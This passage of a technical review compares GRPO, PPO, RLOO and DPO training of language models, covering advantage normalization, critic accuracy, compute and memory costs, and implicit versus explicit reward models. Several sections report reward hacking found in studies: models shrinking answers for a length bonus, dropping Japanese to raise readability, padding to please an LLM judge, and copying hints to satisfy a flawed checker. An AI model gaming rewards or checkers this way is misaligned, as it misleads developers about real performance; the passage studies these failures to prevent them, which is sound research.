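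Nevertheless, the eleven runs that kept both the bonus and GRPO's division all collapsed, except those in a synthetic environment, where training stalled. In ALFWorld, prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to about zero, because the agents had settled into situations that were easy to predict but did not help them complete the task. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise does not stay in a dark room.

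A short calculation explains why the small size of the bonus gave no protection. Suppose every attempt in a group fails. Each reward is then

Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ

where C is the same for all attempts, sᵢ is the prediction score and λ is the weight of the bonus. Subtracting the mean removes C and leaves λ(sᵢ − mean(s)). The standard deviation of the group is λ · std(s), so dividing by it cancels λ:

Aᵢ = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s)

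As long as the bonus accounts for most of the spread, reducing its weight does not change the update at all. Wang checked this with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three cases, and every run ended with a success rate of 1% or less. (Advantages this large are possible because the software pooled up to 200 steps from four attempts into one group.)

When Wang omitted the division, success returned to the level of agents trained without the bonus. No version of the prediction reward measurably beat the matching baseline in ALFWorld or in WebShop, a simulated online store, so omitting the division only removed the harm the bonus had caused.

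Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, reproduced the failure with ordinary math problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. If all five answers in a group are wrong, the shortest has the best score, and GRPO turns that lead into a full-sized advantage. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 71.5% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to an average of 8.0% after 40 updates, by which point its answers were a few tokens long.

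In a typical group of failures, the scores might run from −0.30 to −0.05. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which turns these scores into advantages of about ±1.4. Without the division they are about ±0.12, while a group with both right and wrong answers still produces advantages of about ±0.7. When Yu omitted the division, the model ended at 71.8%. On the harder MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter model fell to 0% with the division and reached 67.5% without it. Most of these figures come from single runs, so they are weak evidence about small differences between methods, but the collapse is far too large to be ordinary variation.

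Another safeguard is to discard groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Yu found that its value depends on whether the filter uses correctness or the score after the length penalty. Filtering on correctness kept accuracy at 75.4%. Filtering on the penalized score let the all-wrong groups through, because their scores differed slightly, and accuracy fell to 4.0%. In a test with widely used training software, changing only this setting moved the final accuracy from 76.3% to 16.0%, and the software gave no warning.

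The danger also depends on how hard the task is for the model and whether the shortcut favors short or long answers. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model began at 91.3% accuracy, and at most one of the 32 groups in a batch was entirely wrong, so the length penalty was rarely the only source of reward differences within a group. When Yu rewarded the longest wrong answer instead, accuracy did not collapse within 40 updates, perhaps because padding, unlike extreme brevity, doesn't remove the answer.

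Neither study used a critic before or after the repair, so the comparison suggests that the division was a cause, together with a reward that gives failures different scores.

### Failures that remain without the division

Omitting the division does not help when the reward itself favors the wrong behavior. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies training on the sum of several rewards. It shows that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. If one reward has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second. The imbalance is the same whether or not the sum is divided by a common number.

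In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually by writing no Japanese at all. One printed example is a simple English paraphrase with a readability score of 0.99.

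The table compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO in this study and in Yu's. For the win rates, GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model's translations against those of the model before training, so a rate below 50% means training made the translations worse.

| Study | Task and measure | GRPO | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu | GSM8K with length penalty, accuracy | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Yu | MATH with length penalty, accuracy | 0.0% | 67.5% |
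| Ichihara and colleagues | English to Japanese, Llama, win rate | 35.6% | 42.6% |
| Ichihara and colleagues | English to Chinese, Llama, win rate | 33.2% | 28.3% |

Dr. GRPO did better than GRPO in four of the five translation settings, but both methods damaged the Llama model. Ichihara and colleagues had more success with more normalization, dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards together. Their Llama models won 68.8% of comparisons in Japanese and 71.7% in Chinese.

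Equal scaling does not always solve the problem either. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sum of rewards can favor whichever goal is easier to reach. Suppose a policy can either write a short guess, which always earns the point for brevity, or work through the problem, which earns the point for correctness 90% of the time. If no answer can do both, guessing earns 1 point and working through the problem earns 0.9 on average, so the best policy under the summed reward always guesses.

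Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates end at this policy whatever behavior it starts with. In their calculations, Dr. GRPO, MO-GRPO and an exact gradient with no sampling noise end there too. A critic is meant to bring noisy updates closer to the exact gradient, so even a perfect critic would only lead the policy more reliably to the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models. When they trained Qwen3-4B on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward, it solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts. When they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, it solved 58.1%. They describe both rewards as legitimate on their own, so the problem was adding them together.

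A single evaluator can fail in a similar way. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on scores from a language model that graded mathematical reasoning against a rubric. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. The answers then grew much longer because the judge gave verbose answers higher scores. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the average reward reached its maximum of 1.0. The judge was giving credit to long wrong answers, and the researchers suspect that the group comparison sped up the decline by giving those answers a positive advantage whenever they outscored others in their group.

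Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a task in which the checker's mistake is known exactly. A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so the model could satisfy the checker by copying the hint without solving the task. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers (30%), copied hints (30%) and answers the checker would reject (40%).

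After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The reward was either 0 or 1, so dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards could not have magnified trivial score differences as it did in Yu's experiment. The checker gave correct answers and copied hints the same reward, so GRPO had no signal favoring the correct ones.

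The paper's theory explains how such errors can reinforce themselves. Training raises the total probability of accepted answers, regardless of how that total splits between correct answers and accepted errors. The larger the share of errors among accepted answers, the more they contribute to the gradient. General changes that make the policy's answers more acceptable can also raise the probability of the errors more than that of the correct answers, or the reverse.

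The outcome therefore depends on how many accepted answers are wrong at the start. In a simplified simulation, correctness improved along with the reward when 10% of accepted answers were initially wrong, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%. Moya and colleagues reversed the failure in the language model by auditing a sample of accepted answers, which added information about correctness that the checker did not provide.

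### Whether the critic was a protection

The critic learns only from the rewards and so adds no independent judgment of what a good answer is, which is a reason not to count it as a protection. It may still help by assigning credit to particular tokens, giving advantages a consistent scale, reducing noise and providing a running forecast of reward that developers could monitor.

Removing the critic most clearly weakens credit assignment. GRPO and RLOO give every token in an answer the same advantage, so in a correct solution they reward a crucial insight, a digression and a corrected mistake equally. PPO can in principle reward them differently, but whether it does in practice depends on the critic's accuracy.

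*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) measured the critic's accuracy on mathematical reasoning, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so at each step of a solution the critic had to predict the chance that the policy would finish correctly. To estimate the true chance, the researchers had the policy complete the solution 256 times from that step and counted the successes.

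The critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the measured value in at most about 65% of cases, and less often early in training. Its errors grew toward the end of a solution. For most of training, it was little better than random guessing at identifying the best of five possible next steps. Yet its explained variance, a standard diagnostic that measures the share of the variation in outcomes its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks, which usually indicates a well-trained critic.

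VinePPO replaces the critic by having the policy complete the solution nine more times from each step and using the average result as the prediction. These estimates were within 0.05 of the measured value in 70% to 90% of cases. That figure makes sampling look somewhat more accurate than it is, because it depends on the many steps where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails. If the true chance is 0.5, the closest estimates nine completions can give are 0.44 and 0.56, both outside the 0.05 margin. The ranking test is more informative, and sampling was consistently better than the critic on that test too.

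VinePPO's more accurate credit gave it higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. It matched PPO's best result in 2.8 times fewer updates with the 7-billion-parameter model and 9 times fewer with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that GRPO and RLOO can keep up with PPO because the critic they omit performed poorly. They tested only two fairly small models, on math problems where the reward arrives at the end. A critic that starts as a copy of a reward model, as InstructGPT's did, may have an easier task.

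Critics do matter elsewhere in reinforcement learning. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO and GRPO on five standard control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) to making a simulated humanoid walk, with ten runs of each configuration. PPO with its critic clearly outperformed every method without one on four of the tasks. The exception was CartPole, where episodes are short and PPO often reached the maximum score and then deteriorated. GRPO did about as well as subtracting the average return of the batch.

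This result does not transfer directly to language models. A control policy starts with no skill, while a language model has had extensive training before reinforcement learning begins. Control tasks also have no prompts, so de Oliveira and colleagues grouped episodes that happened to run in parallel. Their standard PPO setup also used shorter stretches of experience and discounted later rewards slightly. Still, the experiment gives a reason to expect trouble as language models take on long tasks with many actions, because a single score at the end then has to account for more decisions.

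Advantages can keep a consistent scale across prompts without a critic. RLOO and Dr. GRPO also measure them in the units of the reward, so a reward gap of 0.02 produces much smaller advantages than a gap of 1. GRPO loses this property because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Removing that division restores the property without adding a network.

Without a critic, a group of answers also provides no training signal when all of them get the same score, because every group-relative advantage is then zero. Tan and colleagues observed this with right-or-wrong scores. As their model improved, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, and accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 46.3% before falling to 43.0%. They attribute the decline to the lost signal. Accuracy rose to 51.3% when they added rubric scores that compared correct answers only with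 one another.

A critic would provide a learning signal even when every answer in a group is correct. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time and the critic predicts 0.9, each correct answer still gets an advantage of +0.1. In a group of eight, all the answers are correct 43% of the time, and without a critic the policy learns nothing from those groups. RLOO remains unbiased because the groups that contain a failure make up the difference on average, but its signal is less steady than it would be with a critic.

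A group baseline also spreads one evaluator error to the other answers. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, work out the case in which seven of eight answers score 0 and the eighth gets an undeserved high score. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, no matter how high the undeserved score is. If a developer later discards the eighth answer's advantage, the other seven are still penalized. In PPO, the critic's prediction does not depend directly on the other answers, so the error affects them only gradually, as the critic learns from it. To correct the group baseline, Tian and colleagues score every answer a second way and give less weight to answers whose two scores disagree before computing the mean and spread.

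The last possible benefit of a critic is that a developer could watch its predictions during training and investigate when they change suddenly, or when it predicts a high score for text that looks poor. In the second case, however, someone has to recognize without the critic's help that the text is poor. Other measurements can also give much of the same warning. In Yu's runs, the length of the answers and their accuracy on held-out problems made the collapse obvious.

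Moya and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any such monitor. Suppose two situations have the same checker, prompts and starting policy, but the checker accepts only correct answers in the first and some wrong answers in the second. Since the checker gives the same rewards in both, training produces the same distribution of answers, probabilities and gradients, and no procedure that uses only this record can tell the two apart. A critic trained on those rewards is part of the record, so its forecasts can't reveal accepted errors either. In the digit experiment, an accurate critic would have predicted that the checker would accept nearly every answer, even though about 98% of the accepted answers were wrong.

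## What the simpler methods save in compute and engineering

Most of the memory that the simpler methods save comes from dropping the critic. PPO trains the critic but keeps the reward model frozen, and a trained parameter takes eight times as much memory as a frozen one. With 7-billion-parameter networks, dropping the critic frees 112 GB, compared with 14 GB for the reward model. Other needs, such as extra sampling, preference data and checkers, offset some of the savings.

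### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

A frozen network needs about 2 bytes of memory per parameter. Training with Adam, the usual optimizer, raises this to 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that Adam uses to size each step. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same totals and estimates that running a network over a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on that token about 6.

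The table applies these figures to networks of 7 billion parameters each. The last column leaves out the work of generating answers.

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory | Operations per parameter, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference model, reward model | 252 GB | 20 |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 140 GB | 12 |
| GRPO with a rule-based checker | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB | 10 |
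| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB | 8 |
| DPO with precomputed reference probabilities | Policy | None | 112 GB | 6 |

The count assumes that every network stays in GPU memory throughout and shares no weights with the others. It leaves out activations (the intermediate results stored for a network's update) and the caches used in generation, both of which grow with the length and number of answers. RLOO has the same totals as GRPO because it needs the same networks.

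DPO needs 126 GB less than PPO, and the critic accounts for 112 GB of the difference. Under the assumptions here, the critic takes up 44% of PPO's memory and the reward model 6%. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts PPO's total at roughly four times the memory of one model, as if all four networks used the same amount, which obscures the critic's larger share.

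DPO can drop the reference model too, because its training answers are fixed in advance. The developer runs the reference model over the dataset once, stores two log-probabilities for each pair and unloads the model. PPO and GRPO cannot do this when they use a KL penalty, because the policy keeps generating new answers. GRPO also needs only 112 GB if a rule supplies the scores and the developer omits the penalty, as Wei, Pu and colleagues did in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026).

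Removing the critic and reward model saves less memory when they are smaller. A 1.5-billion-parameter critic needs 24 GB instead of 112 GB, which reduces PPO's total to 164 GB. In one test of *ReaL*, the policy had 70 billion parameters and the critic 7 billion. If the reward model also had 7 billion, the four networks would need about 1,386 GB, and removing the critic would save only 8% of that.

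Adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen network, have a similar effect. If each adapter is 1% of the network's size, PPO with four separate base networks needs about 58 GB and GRPO with a reward model needs about 43 GB. Hydra-PPO, a design by Santacroce and colleagues in which all four roles share one base network, would need about 16 GB. The critic's adapter takes up just over 1 GB of that, so dropping the critic would save little memory.

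### Measured savings

Published measurements show that the critic uses a lot of memory and time, but the savings from removing it depend on what else uses them. The table includes an early comparison from *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) and a profile of GRPO's resource use from *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026).

| Source | Model and hardware | Methods compared | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
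| *ReMax* | Llama-2-7B, four A800 GPUs (80 GB each) | PPO, ReMax and DPO | 2.9, 1.8 and 1.4 hours per epoch |
| *Unlocking the Critic* | Qwen3-4B, eight A100 GPUs (80 GB each) | PPO with the critic trained, and with it frozen | 582 and 421 seconds per step; 32.4 and 23.0 GB per GPU |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, H100 GPUs | PPO and GRPO, 2,048 attempts per update | 18–29% fewer GPU-hours for GRPO (estimated) |
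| *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* | Qwen2.5-7B, eight H200 GPUs | GRPO only, 16 answers per prompt | 152 GPU-hours (estimated); 88.9 GiB peak per GPU |

ReMax is a critic-free method that generates a second answer to each prompt by always choosing the most probable token, and uses that answer's score as the baseline. Its developers calculated that PPO needs 319 GB of memory and ReMax 172 GB, which is 46% less. These totals are higher than those above because they include activations. PPO did not fit on four A800s, which hold 320 GB in total, until the researchers moved the optimizer's data out of GPU memory. This slows training and accounts for part of ReMax's speed advantage. With the same workaround, ReMax took 2.0 hours per epoch and was about 1.45 times as fast as PPO, rather than 1.6 times.

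DPO was the fastest of the three and requires no additional time to train a reward model, but it improved the policy least. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO policy beat the supervised model it started from in 68.3% of comparisons, against 78.3% for PPO and 81.4% for ReMax. Comparing hours per epoch therefore overstates DPO's advantage if the developer needs to reach a given quality.

*Unlocking the Critic* separately measures the time and memory needed to train a critic. In PPO, updating the critic took 151 seconds per step, almost as long as updating the policy. The researchers froze the critic instead of removing it, so it still took 37 seconds to process the answers. Subtracting that time too would shorten a step to about 384 seconds, 34% less than in PPO. Freezing the critic also saved 9.4 GB of memory per GPU, more than the 7.0 GB that the byte count predicts, because training a critic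 also requires memory for activations.

By the byte count, a 7-billion-parameter policy and its reference model need about 16 GB per GPU when spread evenly over eight GPUs, but peak use in the GRPO profile was about 95 GB (88.9 GiB). A critic would add 14 GB per GPU plus its activations, so removing one might save far less than 44% of the total. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, puts the saving from dropping the critic at close to half of a run's memory. That fits the count of weights and optimizer data, but most of the memory in a run like this one goes to other things.

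### Fewer stages and fewer settings

DPO doesn't train a reward model or generate text during training. With PPO, the developer has to run a text generator, an evaluator and a training system together, and copy the updated policy back to the generator after each round. According to *OPPO* (2025), generation used less than 40% of GPU capacity on three types of GPU because the policy writes one token at a time. DPO trains on complete answers, whose tokens a GPU can process in parallel.

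Methods without a critic also need less code and have fewer settings to tune. The core of ReMax takes 6 lines of code, compared with more than 30 for PPO, and ReMax drops at least four settings: the critic's learning rate, the coefficient for generalized advantage estimation, the limit on each update, and the number of passes over each batch. GRPO keeps the limit on each update, so it simplifies PPO less than ReMax does. *Back to Basics* cites PPO's sensitivity to tuning as a reason to avoid it.

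People may blame the critic too much for PPO's instability, however. Li, Li and colleagues found that PPO failed when they made between 2 and 16 updates on each batch of answers. The policy's choices became either almost deterministic or increasingly random. Runs with a frozen critic failed in the same ways, and both versions trained stably with a single update per batch. The researchers conclude that the update schedule caused the instability. A good critic still takes preparation. Wei and colleagues pretrained theirs for 250 updates, which took about 50 GPU-hours, for experiments in which a model completes tasks by typing commands in a terminal.

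### Sampling replaces the critic's work

GRPO compares several answers to each prompt, but it can do this without generating more answers in total than PPO. With 128 attempts per update, Wei and colleagues' PPO runs covered 128 tasks with one attempt each, while their GRPO runs covered 8 tasks with 16 attempts each. GRPO requires more generation when it needs a larger batch to learn as well as PPO.

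In the terminal experiments, PPO with 128 attempts per update scored 33.8% on the test tasks and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 attempts per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. The PPO estimate excludes 50 GPU-hours of pretraining for the critic, but including them still brings the total to less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods scored about the same and GRPO used less compute.

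Wei and colleagues explain this through the direction of the updates. A critic makes an update less noisy, but its mistakes can also tilt the update consistently away from the direction that would raise the reward fastest. A larger batch averages out noise but not a consistent tilt. They approximate how closely an update from a batch of B attempts matches the ideal direction by

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c measures how well the average update points in the right direction (1 is perfect) and ν measures the noise. Suppose a critic gives c = 0.9 and ν = 100, while a group baseline gives c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 attempts the results are 0.64 and 0.30, so the critic is well ahead. With 10,000 attempts they are 0.90 and 0.95, and the group baseline wins.

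In small control tasks, this formula closely predicted the measured directions, and noise grew with task length. The language-model results follow the same pattern, with more caveats. The terminal experiments used one training run per setting, and their critics had access to the grading tests, while the policy did not. For a small model on math problems, PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at the two smallest batch sizes, but GRPO had caught up by 1,024 answers per update.

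Generation uses most of the compute on long tasks, so batch size matters more than the compute needed to train a critic. Generation accounted for about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours in the terminal runs. *PEARL* (2026) reports that it took 81.8% of running time in a coding experiment with Qwen3-8B, even though generation had four times as many GPUs as training. Groups also add delay because an answer's advantage can't be computed until the slowest answer in its group is finished.

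Generation leaves much of a GPU idle, so sampling extra answers can add less time than their number suggests. *ReaL* found that GRPO's eightfold larger batch shifted the load toward computation. *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) changes how GRPO updates the policy and matched GRPO's best accuracy with 3.2 to 4.9 times fewer sampled answers.

In *PVPO*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimate the baseline in advance from the reference model's answers. They claim that this adds no time or memory, but with 16 answers for each of about 17,000 math problems, the reference model must generate some 270,000 answers before training starts. They also use a 72-billion-parameter model to find solutions to problems that the reference model never solves.

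### Preference data, checkers and judges

DPO still needs people or models to generate answers and label the pairs. This work has to be repeated as the policy improves, because the old pairs become less informative about the answers it now writes. A reward model lets a developer get more training from the same labels. ReMax trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a public 13-billion-parameter reward model on prompts that had no preference labels, which DPO could not have used without new comparisons. With 20,000 prompts from a public collection, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 92.8% to 94.8%. With 40,000 it fell back to 92.8%, so adding unlabeled prompts helped only up to a point.

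Rule-based checkers need reference answers or tests for every training prompt, and a sandbox for tasks that involve running code. In the terminal experiments, an attempt took 26 to 30 turns on average, with about 2.6 seconds of sandbox time per turn. A GRPO run with 2,048 attempts per update and 200 updates therefore used roughly 8,000 hours of sandbox time. The GPU-hour estimates do not include the processor time this took.

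Tests also need maintenance. Wei and colleagues had to exclude two of the 100 tasks in TB-Lite, one of their test sets. One depended on a missing code repository. The other lacked its input data, so an empty report could earn full marks. A policy could learn to exploit a fault like that during training.

A judge model is another network to run. A frozen judge with 7 billion parameters adds 14 GB of memory, and one with 70 billion adds 140 GB, as much as the first table lists for the entire GRPO setup with a reward model. A developer who uses an outside model instead avoids the extra memory but pays for every answer scored.

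Li, Li and colleagues tried to avoid such overhead by using a trained critic as the evaluator. They froze the critic and converted its prediction for each answer into a pass or fail, so the next stage of training needed no answer labels. That stage took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388 and reached similar accuracy. Preparing the critic had taken 939 GPU-hours and about 560,000 labeled attempts. The run that prepared the critic also produced the starting policy, but a developer who wanted only the critic would need about nine later runs to save as many GPU-hours as that preparation used.

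### Which methods developers use now

Critic-free reinforcement learning became the usual choice for open reasoning models after DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO. *Unlocking the Critic* lists models from the Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax teams among recent systems trained without a critic. Many of these models train on math and code problems, where a checker can replace the reward model too.

DPO can also prepare a policy for reinforcement learning. In the *ReMax* experiments, training with DPO and then ReMax produced a win rate of 84.7%, higher than either method alone. DPO uses little compute to train the policy on existing comparisons, and reinforcement learning then scores the answers the policy writes. This pipeline needs the reward model and sampling that DPO removes, but it still needs no critic.

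Some developers have returned to critics for long tasks. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes one attempt per prompt and uses a critic as the baseline. Each attempt can enter training as soon as it ends. The paper reports that the method helped train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

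In a smaller test, a 30-billion-parameter model fixed 23.0% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified before training, 27.0% after training with a stabilized version of GRPO, and 29.8% after training with the new method. The critic needed extensive pretraining, two updates for every policy update, and frozen attention layers to keep it stable. When Hou and colleagues replaced it with a running average of each prompt's last eight rewards, the results were worse.

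## Whether the implicit reward judges as well as a separate reward model

A reward model usually ranks responses with unfamiliar wording more accurately than the implicit reward of a DPO policy trained on the same comparisons. The implicit reward has sometimes done as well or better, notably on subjects missing from the training data. In theory the two solve the same problem, and researchers disagree about why they differ in practice.

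### The argument that nothing is lost

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that the two are equivalent. Developers usually build both from the same starting model and fit both to the same labeled pairs with the same loss. The answers that the policy writes during RLHF add no new human judgments. By the data processing inequality, a rule from information theory, an intermediate step can lose information about the original data but cannot add any. On this view, training a separate reward model gains nothing and may lose information.

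Swamy and colleagues prove a version of the equivalence without the premise about coverage. Their proof still assumes exact optimization and a rich enough policy class, and it also assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. In their experiments, however, training with a separate reward model consistently produced better policies than DPO. At least one of these premises must therefore fail in practice, and an obvious candidate is the assumption that the policy class is rich enough.

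### When the policy cannot represent the right reward

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can be misspecified when training cannot set each answer's probability freely. DPO can only choose among the implicit rewards that some setting of the policy's weights produces, and it is misspecified if the true reward is not among them.

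DPO then settles for the implicit reward whose predictions best match people's choices, which is the one that minimizes

Σ n(x, y₁, y₂) · KL(p\* ‖ p_θ)

Here p\* is the true probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂, p_θ is that probability under the implicit reward, and n is the number of times the pair appears in the data. A pair with 1,000 labels gets 1,000 times the weight of a pair with one. When no available reward fits every pair, these counts determine which pairs DPO gets wrong.

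Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can only make A more likely by making B less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People choose A 73% of the time, and DPO reproduces this by setting βθ to 1. With β = 1, the probability of A rises to 67%, and the probability of B, the best answer, falls to 9%. The average true reward drops from 2 to 1.85. The implicit reward predicts that people prefer A to B 88% of the time, but they prefer B 73% of the time.

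RLHF avoids this mistake if its reward model is accurate. The policy has the same restriction, but reinforcement learning scores the answers the policy writes, and shifting toward B raises their average reward. With β = 1, the best policy of this form writes B about 66% of the time and gets an average reward of 2.4. DPO would also shift toward B if most of the comparisons were between A and B.

The example assumes unlimited labels and an exact minimum of the DPO loss, so neither scarce data nor poor optimization causes the failure. With limited data, RLHF would also be harder, because a reward model needs enough of the rarer comparisons to learn how good B is.

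Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every answer in the dataset, two for each pair. These extra numbers can account for the part of people's choices that the policy cannot represent. If they were completely free, they could explain all the choices and the policy would learn nothing, so a penalty steers them toward values that satisfy

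E[δ(x, y) ∇ log π_ref(y | x)] = 0

where δ is the extra number and the average runs over the reference model's answers. For small changes to the policy, adding such a δ to the reward does not affect which policy RLHF would choose.

In the three-answer example, shifting the true rewards down by one gives (1, 2, 0), which equals (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0). The policy can represent the first part, which favors B. The second part raises A and B equally, which has no effect on a policy that can only raise one by lowering the other. AuxDPO assigns the second part to the extra numbers and trains the policy on the first.

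In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons between chat answers, and then tested it on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained the model on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

These gains are stronger evidence that AuxDPO works than that the diagnosis behind it is correct. The experiments do not measure how far the true reward lies outside what these models can represent, and the extra numbers might help for another reason, such as absorbing mislabeled pairs. The theory also relies on approximations that hold only when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model.

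### When DPO does as well or better

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF with direct preference optimization (DPO), judging each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. It traces differences between the methods to what each model can represent and how much it can learn from a limited number of comparisons. With unlimited data, only representation matters. The outcome then depends on which model is too limited, and RLHF is at a disadvantage when the reward model is.

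| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | The methods tie | RLHF ties or wins |
| **Reward model cannot represent it** | DPO ties or wins | Either can win |

When the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and DPO again perform equally well. Online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new answers for comparison, can then outperform both because the comparisons concentrate on answers the current policy gives. But Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the policy is limited and online DPO still does worse than RLHF.

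A separate reward model can be a bottleneck when it is much smaller than the policy it trains. OpenAI, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy. DPO avoids that bottleneck by fitting the large model directly to the preference data.

Shi and colleagues tested the theory on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using another model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak and worse when only the reward model was weak. These experiments are small, and the true reward came from a model of similar size, whose scores may be easier to learn than people's preferences.

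When comparisons are limited, DPO can do worse than training a separate reward model, even if the policy and the reward model can each represent what they need to. This is because a policy's logits act as Q-values, and the reward itself may be much simpler and so easier to learn from limited data.

To show this, Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers, in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model can learn to ignore the other features. A policy must also account for the second token's expected reward, which can depend on all d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks at least as fast as √(k log d / n), up to minor factors, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. If d = 10,000 and k = 10, the reward model needs on the order of 100 comparisons and DPO on the order of 10,000.

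The task shows that such a gap can exist, but not how large it would be in a real language model. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the explicit reward model's advantage appeared as the data became scarcer, whether the labels marked the better answer or the safer one.

### Early evidence on unfamiliar data

Shi and colleagues point out that RLHF produces the best policy for its learned reward, while DPO produces the best policy for its implicit reward. Which method does better therefore depends on which reward is more accurate. The usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.

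Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of the implicit reward and a separate reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They used three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and trained each kind of reward on one of three comparison datasets. They tested the rewards on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets.

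On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model were about even, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time. The implicit reward's losses were modest, with Lin and colleagues reporting a mean drop in accuracy of 3% and a maximum of 7%.

Two other tests each changed one thing. In the first, the prompts stayed the same but a different model, Llama 3 8B, generated the answers. In the second, the implicit and explicit rewards were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both.

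The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) shows a wider gap between publicly released models. The implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO picked the preferred answer in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model of similar size, picked it in 70.0%. The two models learned from different data, so the benchmark cannot show how much of the gap comes from how they compute their scores.

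### Why implicit rewards follow particular words

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) train an implicit reward model and a separate reward model from the same base model, on the same data and with the same loss, changing only how the score is computed.

A language model turns any text into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that captures much of the text's meaning. An explicit reward model computes its score from the representation of the whole prompt and answer, h(x, y), by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up the results:

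r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

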